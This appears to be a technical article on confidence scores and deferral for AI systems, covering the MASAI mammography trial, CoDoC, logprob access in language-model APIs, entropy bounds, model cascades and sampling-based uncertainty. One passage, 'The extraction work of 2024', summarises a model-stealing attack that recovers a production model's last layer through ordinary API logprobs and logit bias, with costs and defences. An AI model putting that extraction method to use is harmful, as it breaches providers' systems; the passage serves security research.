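| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

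AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false positives. There were fewer readings because the routing rule assigned a second reading only to women at level 10 or with no score, about 4,200 in the AI-supported group. Consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case, were about equally common in both groups.

The result on interval cancers is reassuring. The rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The interval also includes 1, so the result doesn't show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

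The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the gap should have been much wider. Some might have surfaced later or never, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ tumours, the kind most likely to be harmless, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern.

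MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the routing together. The extra detection may come more from the marks than from the choice between one reader and two, so a hospital that bought only the ten-level score shouldn't expect the same improvement.

### Why ten levels were enough

The routing depended only on whether the score was level 10. Ties within a level would lower an AUROC but did not affect the number of readers, because everyone at the same level was treated alike. In earlier studies with the same version of Transpara, 87 to 90% of screen-detected cancers were at level 10, which supported the cut-off before the trial began. In MASAI, the share was 85%.

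If the hospital had also sent women at level 9 to two readers, second readings would have covered 15% of women instead of 7%, and 95% of the cancers found instead of 85%. A hospital that weighs missed cancers and extra work differently could choose another of the ten levels as its cutoff without asking the provider for more data.

Level 10 was still too coarse to mark out the riskiest 1% of examinations, for which the researchers told readers to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They had to use the continuous score instead, with a cut-off of 9.8 taken from the scores in their own screening population. Among the first 39,996 women, the group above the cut-off had 278 cancers per 1,000, while the rest of level 10 had about 30. A hospital given only whole levels could not have separated the two groups. As with rounded softmax scores, the exact score matters most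 at the top of the scale, in this case because most of the cancers are there.

Calibration did not carry over perfectly either. Each level was meant to contain a tenth of examinations, but level 1 contained 21% and level 10 contained 7.2%, so the hospital needed more than a quarter fewer planned second readings than the calibration implied. Differences in the women screened, the equipment or both could explain this. The shift did no visible harm, but a similar one at another hospital could move cancers below the cut-off even if the rule stayed the same.

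PRAIM, an observational study in the German screening programme, used an even coarser output. Its system labelled scans as normal only when it was confident enough, and left the rest unlabelled. At least one radiologist used the AI-supported viewer to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, and the study compared them with 201,079 women whose radiologists didn't use it. Such a label is enough to sort a reading list, but the hospital can't move the boundary between normal and unlabelled scans.

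### Low scores from unfamiliar images

A disease score can be low because the breast looks healthy or because the image hides the disease. If an artefact covers a tumour, the model may put the image at level 1, the same level as clear mammograms from healthy women. An unfamiliar scanner could change the texture of every image and push all the scores up or down. Reporting the score to more decimal places would not help, because it measures resemblance to cancer, and detecting unfamiliar images requires a measure of resemblance to the training data.

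One of MASAI's two safeguards against this was the radiologist who read every mammogram and could ask for a new one if the quality or positioning was poor. Radiologists did so for 44 women in the AI-supported group and 52 in the other. CoDoC has no such safeguard for the images it leaves to the model.

The second was the handling of missing scores. Transpara gave no score for 368 examinations in the AI-supported group, nearly all because of software failures, and these got the standard reading. This default is sensible but covers only images the software can't process, and an unfamiliar image may go through without an error. The MASAI papers don't describe a separate test of whether a mammogram resembles the training data.

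The provider could add an internal detector that uses the model's features, as ViM does for photographs, and returns "no score" for an unfamiliar mammogram. Hospitals that follow the MASAI procedure already have a rule for mammograms without a score. The detector would have to be good at recognising bad mammograms in particular, and the results on ImageNet give little assurance that it would be.

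There is little direct evidence on how screening models perform with new equipment. MASAI used one type of mammography machine, so it can't show what happens when the machine changes. Lång and colleagues expect performance to vary with image processing, though probably by less than it varies between radiologists, and they call for monitoring of any system in use. The makers of Transpara trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from several manufacturers' machines in over ten countries, which should help with familiar types of equipment. PRAIM included machines from five vendors, which better reflects ordinary practice, but testing a model on several known machines is different from testing it on a new one.

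The nearest evidence in the CoDoC study comes from the US community centre, whose patients were new to the diagnostic model. The model performed clearly worse there than in the UK. The cases may also have been harder, since the US radiologists had a sensitivity of 50.0%, compared with 62.7% for the first British reader. The equipment, patients and local practice all differed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

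CoDoC improved on both the model and the radiologists at that centre after the researchers refitted its deferral rule to 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. Refitting corrects for a shift that affects a whole site if the site has already collected outcomes. It does little for a single spoiled image with a low score, or for the first weeks with a new scanner.

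Without knowing outcomes, a hospital can watch for a general shift by counting how many examinations fall at each level. If the share at level 10 dropped from 7% to 3% in the month after a new scanner arrived, the hospital should investigate before relying on the old cut-off. This method needs only the ten levels, but it works only on batches of images. The MASAI researchers also plan to keep the trial's mammograms so they can rerun them on updated versions of the software and compare the results with the known outcomes.

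### Deferral as an extra class

CoDoC adds its rule to a finished model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead train the model and the deferral rule together. The network gets one more output, "defer", beside the ordinary classes, and softmax runs over all of them. If q is the resulting vector and y the true class, the loss for one training case is

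−log q_y − c log q_defer

where c is 1 if the expert's recorded answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first term rewards the network for predicting the true class, and the second rewards it for deferring on cases the expert gets right.

On average, this loss is smallest when each class's output is proportional to its true probability and the "defer" output is proportional to the expert's chance of being right. For a mammogram with a 30% chance of cancer that a radiologist would judge correctly 90% of the time, the three quantities are 0.3 for cancer, 0.7 for no cancer and 0.9 for deferring. Dividing by their sum, 1.9, gives outputs of 0.16, 0.37 and 0.47, so the system defers. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.19, 0.44 and 0.38, and the system would answer "no cancer". An ideally trained network therefore defers exactly when the expert is more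 likely to be right than the network's best guess is.

The network can base this choice on anything in the image. Two mammograms with the same cancer score might differ in breast density, and radiologists might be much better at reading one than the other, but CoDoC has to treat them alike. It deferred more often for British women over 70, on whom the model had poor specificity, but only because their scores fell in the deferral band more often. An extra class might also help with the two tuberculosis products that gained nothing from CoDoC, if the X-rays show which patients the radiologists would judge better.

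The model itself decides whether to defer, so the provider can release only a diagnosis or "defer" and withhold every score. But training requires expert opinions on many cases, and a hospital whose radiologists have different strengths from those experts would need the provider to retrain the model. Regulators may require a medical model to stay fixed once it is in use, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues built CoDoC as a wrapper. The model also learns when to defer from its training data, so it won't necessarily defer more often on images from a new scanner.

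## Language-model services that return a few token probabilities

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 probabilities for each token it generates. OpenAI's API returns at most 20 of them, and none for some of its most capable models. With 20, a client can compute several confidence scores exactly and bound others. But many models now generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the answer's probability is then conditional on that reasoning, which makes it a narrower measure than most clients want.

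### Which services return logprobs

According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference for its chat interface, a client that turns on the `logprobs` option receives the log probability (logprob) of each token in the answer. The client can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the service sometimes returns fewer. If the model picks a token outside the 20 most likely, the service reports a placeholder logprob of −9999.

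These options don't work with every model. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, and the client can usually set how much effort the model spends on them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob options from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". Some models have no such setting:

| Model | Can the client turn reasoning off? | Logprobs |
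|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Unavailable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Apparently available with reasoning off |

The rule would make little sense unless the models in the last row return logprobs, though OpenAI does not say explicitly that they do. A client that wants logprobs therefore has to give up either the strongest models or reasoning.

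The rules for the newest models are less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces two successors, and a newer version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion* uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example request. That version still gives a limit of 20 tokens. However, it describes the whole interface and warns that support differs between models, so clients will have to test both new models.

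One developer who used GPT-4o's logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents had to remove them after moving to GPT-5 mini, according to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Staying on the old model would work only until January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Users have also reported errors on models that do return logprobs. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 worked with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These are individual reports, and the faults may have been temporary.

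In that thread, a request that set the number of alternatives but omitted a second option succeeded without returning any logprobs. This result matters more for automated checks, because client code that treats an empty list as passing the check will accept every answer. The code should decline or defer when the list is empty.

Google's programming library has a logprobs option, but a user who tried it with Gemini 2.0 Flash reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that the service rejected the request as unsupported for that model. Anthropic's interface has traditionally not offered token probabilities. Both companies change their interfaces often, so a client should check the current reference for the exact model it will use.

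### The extraction work of 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that paying customers could use a commercial model's ordinary interface to recover its last layer, which turns features into logits. This cost under $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last layer reveals how many features the model uses, which OpenAI had kept secret, but it is not enough to run a copy of the model.

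The attack was much cheaper when a client could combine logprobs with an option that raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens. That option has ordinary uses, such as stopping a model from using a particular word. Carlini and colleagues suggested several defences, including a ban on using the two together. This ban makes the attack more expensive but still possible, because a slower version works without logprobs. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after hearing about the attack.

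That ban has little effect on honest clients, since the usual confidence scores don't require changing any logits. The limit of 20 tokens and the lack of logprobs for reasoning models affect them more. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain why logprobs are unavailable for those models.

### Scores for a whole answer

An answer of T tokens has T probabilities, p_1 to p_T, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. The client has to combine them into one score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, a study of confidence in models that reason, list length-normalised probability and mean token probability among the standard choices. Both are averages, and the older alternative is the plain product:

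sequence probability = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

length-normalised probability = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) Σ_t log p_t )

mean token probability = (1/T) Σ_t p_t

Sequence probability is the chance that the model would write exactly this answer, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Length normalisation removes that effect but can hide one very doubtful token among many safe ones. These three invented answers show both problems:

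| Answer | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Mean token probability | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens: 19 at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 20 tokens, all at 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 200 tokens, all at 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the doubtful token in the first answer is the number in "take 50 milligrams", a client would want to decline that answer before the second. All three combined scores rank the first answer higher, and only the lowest token probability ranks it lower. In other answers, though, the lowest token probability may be low only because the model divided its prediction between two synonyms.

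None of these scores is the probability that the answer is correct. A model may put nearly all its probability on Canberra as the capital of Australia but split it between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which lowers the sequence probability of each. Asking for a single letter from a list of options avoids much of this splitting. The top-20 list will usually include all four letters of a four-way question, so the client can treat the model as an ordinary classifier. With A at 0.62, B at 0.20, C at 0.10 and D at 0.03, dividing by their sum of 0.95 gives A an MSP of 0.65. As with image classifiers, the client can't recover MaxLogit or the energy score.

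The placeholder of −9999 needs special handling. Suppose an answer has 99 tokens with a probability of 1 and one token with the placeholder. Its length-normalised probability is exp(−99.99), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while its mean token probability is 0.99. Neither is a sensible estimate. However, the token's probability can't exceed that of the 20th token on the list. If that is 0.001, the length-normalised probability is at most 0.93.

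It may not be rare for an answer to contain a token outside the top 20. If such tokens hold 0.1% of the probability at each position, and the service samples from the full distribution, a 300-token answer has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

### Limits on the entropy

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across the possible tokens at one position, regardless of which token it outputs. The exact value requires the whole distribution, but a client with only the top k probabilities can calculate lower and upper bounds.

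Let p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ … ≥ p_k be the probabilities on the list, and let r be what remains after subtracting their sum from 1. The listed tokens contribute a known amount to the entropy:

A = −Σ_{i=1}^{k} p_i log p_i

The other V − k tokens in a vocabulary of V share r between them, and none of them can have a probability above p_k, or it would be on the list. Entropy is highest when the remainder is spread as evenly as possible. Each unlisted token then has r / (V − k), which gives the upper limit:

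H_max = A + r log( (V − k) / r )

Entropy is lowest when as few tokens as possible hold the remainder. As many tokens as will fit then have probability p_k, and one more takes whatever is left. If m is r / p_k rounded down and e = r − m p_k, the lower limit is

H_min = A − m p_k log p_k − e log e

where the last term is zero if nothing is left over.

Suppose the five listed probabilities are 0.60, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. These five tokens contribute 1.02 nats to the entropy and leave a probability of 0.10 for the rest. That remainder adds at most 1.38 nats, if it is spread evenly over the other 99,995 tokens, and at least 0.39, if it is concentrated in five tokens at 0.02 each. The entropy is therefore between 1.41 and 2.40 nats.

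A common shortcut is to divide the five probabilities by their sum, 0.90, and compute the entropy of the result. This gives 1.03 nats, which is below the lowest possible value. Another shortcut treats all the unlisted tokens as a single token with probability 0.10, which gives 1.25 nats. This is also too low, because a token with probability 0.10 would have been third on the list.

The shortcuts can also rank two positions in the wrong order. If the five probabilities at another position are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, they add up to 1, so the entropy is exactly 1.34. Renormalised entropy would rank this position as more uncertain than the first, at 1.34 against 1.03, although the first position's true entropy is at least 1.41. Such errors lower the AUROC, and moving the threshold can't fix them.

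A client can instead compare its threshold with the lower and upper limits on the entropy. If it declines anything above 1.3 nats, the entropy at the first position is certainly too high, though the client would have accepted it using the renormalised score. If the threshold is 2.5 nats, the entropy is certainly low enough to accept. At 2.0 nats, the entropy could be on either side of the threshold, so a cautious client would decline. For an answer of many tokens, the average entropy lies between the average of the lower limits and the average of the upper limits.

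The client needs the vocabulary size V only to compute the upper limit, and a rough estimate is enough. Doubling V in the example raises the limit by about 0.07.

### How good an approximation top-k entropy is

*EAGer*, a method published in 2025, generates alternative continuations where a model's token entropy is high, and relies on the claim that top-K entropy approximates the full entropy well. The example above is a counterexample for K = 5, since the true entropy is between 1.4 and 2.3 times the renormalised top-5 entropy. How much this matters depends on how much probability lies outside the top K.

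When r is a whole multiple of p_k, the gap between the limits is

H_max − H_min = r log( (V − k) p_k / r )

The gap shrinks almost in proportion to the remainder r, so a longer list helps only as far as it reduces r. If a client has a top-20 list from the same vocabulary and the 20th token has a probability of r/10, the gap is 0.92 nats when r is 0.10, 0.09 nats when r is 0.01, and 0.009 nats when r is 0.001.

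An artificial distribution over 100,000 tokens shows the effect of k. Each token's probability is proportional to 1 / rank², so the second token is a quarter as likely as the first. The full distribution's entropy is 1.64 nats.

| k | Probability on the list | Renormalised entropy | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.0% | 0.99 | 1.40 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 97.0% | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.83 |
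| 100 | 99.4% | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.67 |

With 20 tokens listed, the renormalised entropy is still 15% too low, even though the list covers 97% of the probability. The unlisted tokens contribute a larger share of the entropy than of the total probability because entropy weights each probability by its negative logarithm, which is larger for less likely tokens.

Real distributions vary from one token to the next. Halfway through a common phrase, a model may give nearly all its probability to one token, and then even a top-5 list gives almost exactly the right entropy. Many positions in ordinary text are like this, so the error averaged over a whole text could be small, and the claim in *EAGer* could hold on average. But an abstention rule needs to find the positions where the model spreads its probability widely, and the error is largest there.

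*EAGer* can also tolerate less accurate scores than an abstention rule can. It uses them to identify high-entropy positions and decide where to use more computation, so a mistake wastes some computation or misses a useful alternative. Mistakes are more serious for a client that uses a fixed threshold to accept medical or legal answers. Such a client could measure the error at k = 5 and k = 20 by running questions like its own on an open-weight model, which gives access to every probability.

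### Probabilities after hidden reasoning

Suppose a service did return logprobs for the final answer of a reasoning model. The model writes some reasoning r and then an answer y to the question x, so the logprob the client sees is log p(y | x, r). This measures how sure the model is of the answer once it has settled on that reasoning. The probability of the answer before any reasoning takes an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

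p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Suppose a model's reasoning about a sum leads to 42 in 60% of attempts and to 36 in the other 40%. The model then writes the result it reached with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. A client that receives 42 sees a probability of 0.99, but the overall chance that the model answers 42 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. The entropy of the answer is 0.67 nats before the reasoning and 0.06 nats after it.

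The same thing happens with an ensemble. If each reasoning path is treated as a member, the total entropy of 0.67 splits into an average entropy of 0.06 and a disagreement of 0.62, allowing for rounding. A client that sees one answer sees only one member, so it learns almost nothing about the disagreement. Repeating the question would reveal it, but according to OpenAI, newer OpenAI models reject the option that sets the number of answers per request, so the client has to send each repeat separately.

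The token probabilities of an answer given after reasoning are still somewhat useful, because a low probability can indicate that the reasoning ended without a clear result. A high one shows little more than that the model repeated the conclusion it had already reached.

Turning reasoning off doesn't completely avoid the problem. A model may still work through the steps in its visible answer, which again makes the final number conditional on them, though the client can then read those steps and see their logprobs.

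### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Li and colleagues distinguish "query uncertainty", which is the uncertainty before reasoning, from "reasoning uncertainty", which takes the reasoning into account. They tried to estimate reasoning uncertainty as the chance that an answer is correct given the question and the particular reasoning that led to it. They used eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems, from school-level to competition questions.

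UQAC, an existing method, uses the model's attention weights to select the tokens that most influenced the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Replacing each of those probabilities with the average for the whole text reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 30.8% to 23.6%. Even using one constant for all the texts from a given model usually worked better than using the real probabilities. With a constant, the product depends only on how many tokens the method selected, so the number of tokens seemed to matter more than their probabilities.

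That led them to a simpler method, which they call divergent token confidence (DTC):

1. Take the finished reasoning and run a second, smaller model over the same text.
2. At each token, compare the two models' probabilities for what comes next.
3. Count the tokens where the difference exceeds a threshold θ.
4. Convert the count m into a confidence score that falls in a straight line from 0.95 at m = 0 to 0.05 at m = 10, and stays there.

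The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the disagreement of a two-member ensemble. Li and colleagues chose θ separately for each model family on 100 training problems. A second version of the score raises the mean token probability to the power m + 4, so it uses both the count and the probabilities.

| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard scores over the full text | 32.7–42.4% | 72.7–73.8% |
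| UQAC with the average probability | 23.6% | 66.7% |
| DTC, count only | 13.0% | 75.3% |
| DTC, count and mean probability | 13.2% | 80.8% |

The standard scores here are length-normalised probability, mean token probability and an entropy-based score. Li and colleagues computed them from the probability of every token in both the reasoning and the answer. The models were badly overconfident by these scores, even though the scores used more information than OpenAI gives clients for any reasoning model.

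The AUROC column matters more for a client that sets its abstention threshold from test data. By that measure, counting alone is only slightly better than the standard scores, but the version that also uses the mean probability is clearly better. This suggests that the probabilities still help rank answers, despite the paper's title.

The calibration figures also need some care because Li and colleagues computed ECE on repeated subsamples, which may have had about as many right answers as wrong ones. That would explain two of the reported values. On one set of problems, Gemma3-27B was right 89.2% of the time, so a score of 1 for every answer would be off by about 11 percentage points, yet the reported ECE of its mean token probability is 44.5%. On a much harder set, Qwen2.5-7B was right 9.1% of the time, and the reported ECE is almost the same, 44.4%.

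If so, DTC's scores are calibrated for a test on which the model gets half the answers right. A score of 0.5 would correspond to about an 89% chance of a correct answer for Gemma3-27B on the easier problems and 9% for Qwen2.5-7B on the harder ones. A client would have to recalibrate the score on its own questions, as it would with MSP. The count may also partly measure length, because a longer solution has more places where two models can disagree. All the tests were in mathematics, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

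DTC also works without the original model's probabilities. In a second experiment, two small Qwen models read the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, and DTC counted the tokens on which the two disagreed. Across four competitions, the ECE was between 9.4% and 12.7%, and the AUROC was between 67.9% and 78.7%. A client could run this version itself, but it would need the complete reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries, which have different tokens, so only the provider could run the method as designed on their models.

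### Entropy calculated by the provider

The provider has every probability at every step, including during the hidden reasoning, so it can calculate the exact token entropy with very little extra computation. It could return one entropy value per token, or one average for the answer. For a 300-token answer, returning 20 logprobs per token gives someone copying the model 6,000 numbers to train on. Returning the token entropies instead would give them 300 numbers, and returning the average would give them one.

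Returning a single number would also mean the client didn't have to account for the missing tail. In the five-token example, the service could return the true entropy, say 1.9 nats, instead of a list that only places it between 1.41 and 2.40 nats. Returning both the entropy and the list, however, would give anyone trying to copy the model some information about the tail.

The client would need to know the number's unit and which tokens it covers. An average of 0.30 nats is 0.43 bits. An average over both the reasoning and the answer would mostly describe the reasoning, which is often much longer. For the sum with two likely results, exact entropy over the answer alone would still be close to zero. To measure how often the model reaches a different result, the provider would have to run the reasoning several times and pay for each run.

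According to OpenAI, clients of its chat interface can request moderation of their input and the model's output, and choose for each whether to receive scores or have harmful content blocked. The moderation model rates categories of harmful content, not uncertainty, but a service could return an uncertainty score in a similar way.

OpenAI used to return an identifier for the configuration that produced each answer, which let clients notice changes to the system, but its API reference now marks that field as deprecated. Resending reference inputs to detect changes works less well with a language model than with a classifier, because the model's answers vary even when the system hasn't changed.

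### Passing uncertain queries to a larger model

A provider can also act on its confidence scores without publishing them. In a model cascade, a small model answers every query first. If its confidence is above a threshold, the client gets that answer. Otherwise, the cascade defers the query to a larger and more expensive model instead of to the clinician.

If the small model costs c per query, the large one costs C, and the cascade defers a share d of queries, the average cost is

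c + d × C

The cascade is cheaper than using the large model for every query when d, the fraction of queries deferred, is less than 1 − c / C, where c and C are the small and large models' prices per query. If the small model is a tenth of the price and defers 30% of queries, the average cost is 40% of the large model's. If the small model is right on 95% of the queries it keeps and the large model is right on 70% of the harder queries it receives, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70%, or 87.5%.

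As with CoDoC, deferring helps only on questions where the larger model does better. If both models fail on the same questions, perhaps because the answers depend on events after their training, deferring the low-scoring ones doesn't improve the answers. A provider that wants to limit errors as well as cost could add a second threshold, below which the larger model declines to answer.

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested a cascade called *FrugalGPT* on judging from news headlines which way the price of gold was moving. The cascade sent queries to two cheaper models, GPT-J and J1-L, before GPT-4. It cost 80% less than sending every headline to GPT-4 and was about 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. These models are long out of date, and the saving depends on the price difference between the models, which was very large at the time.

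*FrugalGPT* used a small separate model, rather than logprobs, to decide when to defer. This model was trained on past queries and predicted from the question and the answer whether the answer was right. Clients as well as providers can use this method, but it requires labelled examples of the task.

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta et al., 2024) did test token probabilities, on FLAN-T5 models. Using sequence probability to decide when to defer ran into the length problem described above. A rule trained on the individual token probabilities worked considerably better than multiplying or averaging them. Adding the models' internal features improved results further, but this requires access to the models themselves.

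A client can build its own cascade from OpenAI's models by sending each query to GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, computing a score from the logprobs, and passing the doubtful queries to GPT-6 Astra. The score would apply only to Luna's answers. Astra would receive the hardest queries and return no probabilities with its answers.

When the provider runs the cascade, the client may not know which of the two models answered. If the service also returns logprobs, this makes them harder to interpret, because a length-normalised probability of 0.9 could be a bad sign from one model and normal for the other. A single threshold would then treat the two models' answers differently for no good reason. The provider could avoid this by returning the name of the model that answered, which would reveal almost nothing useful to someone trying to copy the models.

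## Language-model confidence when only text is returned

Anthropic's models and OpenAI's strongest ones return text without token probabilities. Users can still ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. These scores sometimes rank answers better than token probabilities do. But agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and researchers have mostly tested whether it detects wrong answers, not whether it detects unfamiliar questions.

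### Ten answers to one question

A language model usually draws its tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a client asks ten times what year a bridge opened. Seven replies give 1932, two give 1933 and one gives 1923, though the wording varies.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses such samples to check one particular answer. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, describe the procedure:

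1. Get an answer, then sample several more answers to the same question.
2. Judge how consistent each sample is with the first answer.
3. Combine the judgements into one score. Low consistency means high uncertainty.

If the client's first answer was 1932, seven of the ten samples agree with it, so its inconsistency is 0.3. If the first answer was 1923, only one sample agrees with it, so its inconsistency is 0.9.

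Semantic entropy scores the question instead of one answer. The client groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The original method weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, which requires logprobs. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) also describes a count-only form, in which a group's probability is its share of the samples. This is the vote entropy of an ensemble, with samples in place of members and groups in place of classes.

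Groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms in the entropy formula are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10, about 2.30, if they all differed. It is the same whether the client uses 1932 or 1923, so the client should also take its answer from the largest group.

The grouping usually needs a second model. Ou and colleagues mention a small one, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, which the client can run itself. If the small model wrongly split the seven matching answers into groups of four and three, the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28. Answers that differ in detail, such as "1932" and "March 1932", are a likely cause of such mistakes. Long answers are harder to group because two 300-word replies rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the client may have to check them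 claim by claim.

### Answers that ten samples miss

Ten samples give only a rough picture of what the model might answer. If an answer has a probability of 5%, the chance that none of the ten samples contains it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The client would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Suppose the model assigns 95% probability to a wrong year and 5% to the right one. The true entropy is 0.20 nats, but in 60% of cases all ten samples agree and the estimate is 0. Unanimous samples are still evidence against a much less concentrated distribution. If the model's most likely answer had a probability of only 70%, all ten samples would give that answer less than 3% of the time.

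The service's sampling settings can also hide the model's uncertainty. Many services offer nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. If the two years differ in their first token and the model gives 95% probability to the wrong year, a 90% threshold would make every sample return that year, however many samples the client took.

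Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues argue that entropy methods go wrong by ignoring the answers they haven't seen. They propose measuring uncertainty by the total probability of those answers:

unobserved probability = 1 − Σ p(s), summed over the distinct answers s in the sample

In their example, a model asked where St Peter's Basilica is has produced "vatican" and "vatican city". It starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The two answers therefore have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for answers not yet observed. The calculation has to include the probability of stopping, because otherwise "vatican" would be assigned the full 0.8, which already includes the probability of "vatican city".

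On 500 general-knowledge questions answered by falcon-40b-instruct, unobserved probability predicted wrong answers about as well as an entropy computed from sequence probabilities. It also worked with a single sample, whereas the performance of the entropy methods depended on the number of samples. Entropy computed only from answer counts can't work with one sample, because one answer makes one group and the entropy is always 0.

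A client that receives only text can't compute the unobserved probability, because the formula needs the probability of each answer. A rough substitute is the Good–Turing estimate, the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. For the bridge it is 1 in 10. For ten unanimous samples it is 0, so it doesn't help when all the samples agree, which is when an estimate is most needed.

Logprobs are therefore most valuable to a client that can make only one query. But unobserved probability captures only part of the uncertainty, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the unobserved probability is zero once both have been sampled, even though the uncertainty between them remains.

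### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest substitute is to ask the model for its confidence. Li and colleagues, whose method of counting divergent tokens appeared in the previous section, tried three ways of asking DeepSeek-V3.2 on four sets of competition mathematics problems:

| What the prompt asked for | Average accuracy | AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 57.5% | – | – |
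| An answer and a confidence figure | 51.5% | 78.2–86.8% | 40.2% |
| Several likely answers with probabilities | 44.9% | 79.3–88.4% | 32.1% |
| A probability distribution over answers | 49.1% | 74.3–86.2% | 32.4% |

The stated confidence figures ranked answers well but were far too high. For the single confidence figure, the calibration error stays near 40% on all four sets, although accuracy ranges from 38% to 67%. As with the study's other calibration results, the size of the error may partly reflect how the researchers sampled the test cases.

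Asking for confidence also made the answers worse. On the hardest set, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 27.1% when the prompt asked for several answers with probabilities. A client can avoid this by getting the answer first and asking for the confidence in a second request.

Li and colleagues also combined stated confidence with m, their count of divergent tokens, again by raising the confidence to the power m + 4. A stated confidence of 95% with three divergent tokens becomes 0.95^7, or 70%. For the single confidence figure, this adjustment cut the ECE to between 3.7% and 10.5% and changed the AUROC by less than one point. Like the count itself, the adjustment requires the full text of the model's reasoning.

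The confidence that smaller models state is a much less reliable guide to whether their answers are correct. On general-knowledge questions, Ou and colleagues found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 73.14% for Qwen3-4B but only 51.83% for Llama-3.2-3B, which is hardly better than guessing.

### Conformal prediction from counts

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. Many versions start from logits, but counts of sampled answers also work. For a target of 90%, a simple version looks like this:

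1. Collect, say, 99 questions with known answers that resemble the questions to come.
2. Sample ten answers to each one. Score the right answer by the share of samples that did not give it.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, sample ten answers and keep each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With n questions and a tolerated miss rate α, the position of the cut-off is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the cut-off is 0.8, the client keeps every answer that at least two of the ten samples gave. For the bridge question, it keeps 1932 and 1933 and drops 1923. The client might then answer when it has kept exactly one answer and defer otherwise.

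The 90% is an average over all questions, and it holds only if new questions are like the 99. This client would act only on the questions that produce a single answer, and those answers could be right less than 90% of the time.

The method does reveal one problem that agreement doesn't. Suppose that for 15 of the 99 questions, none of the ten samples is right. The right answer then scores 1 on those questions, and the cut-off is also 1 because only 84 scores are lower. To meet the target, a set would have to include every possible answer, even ones the model never gave. The client learns that it can't reach 90% with this model, though it could still reach 80%.

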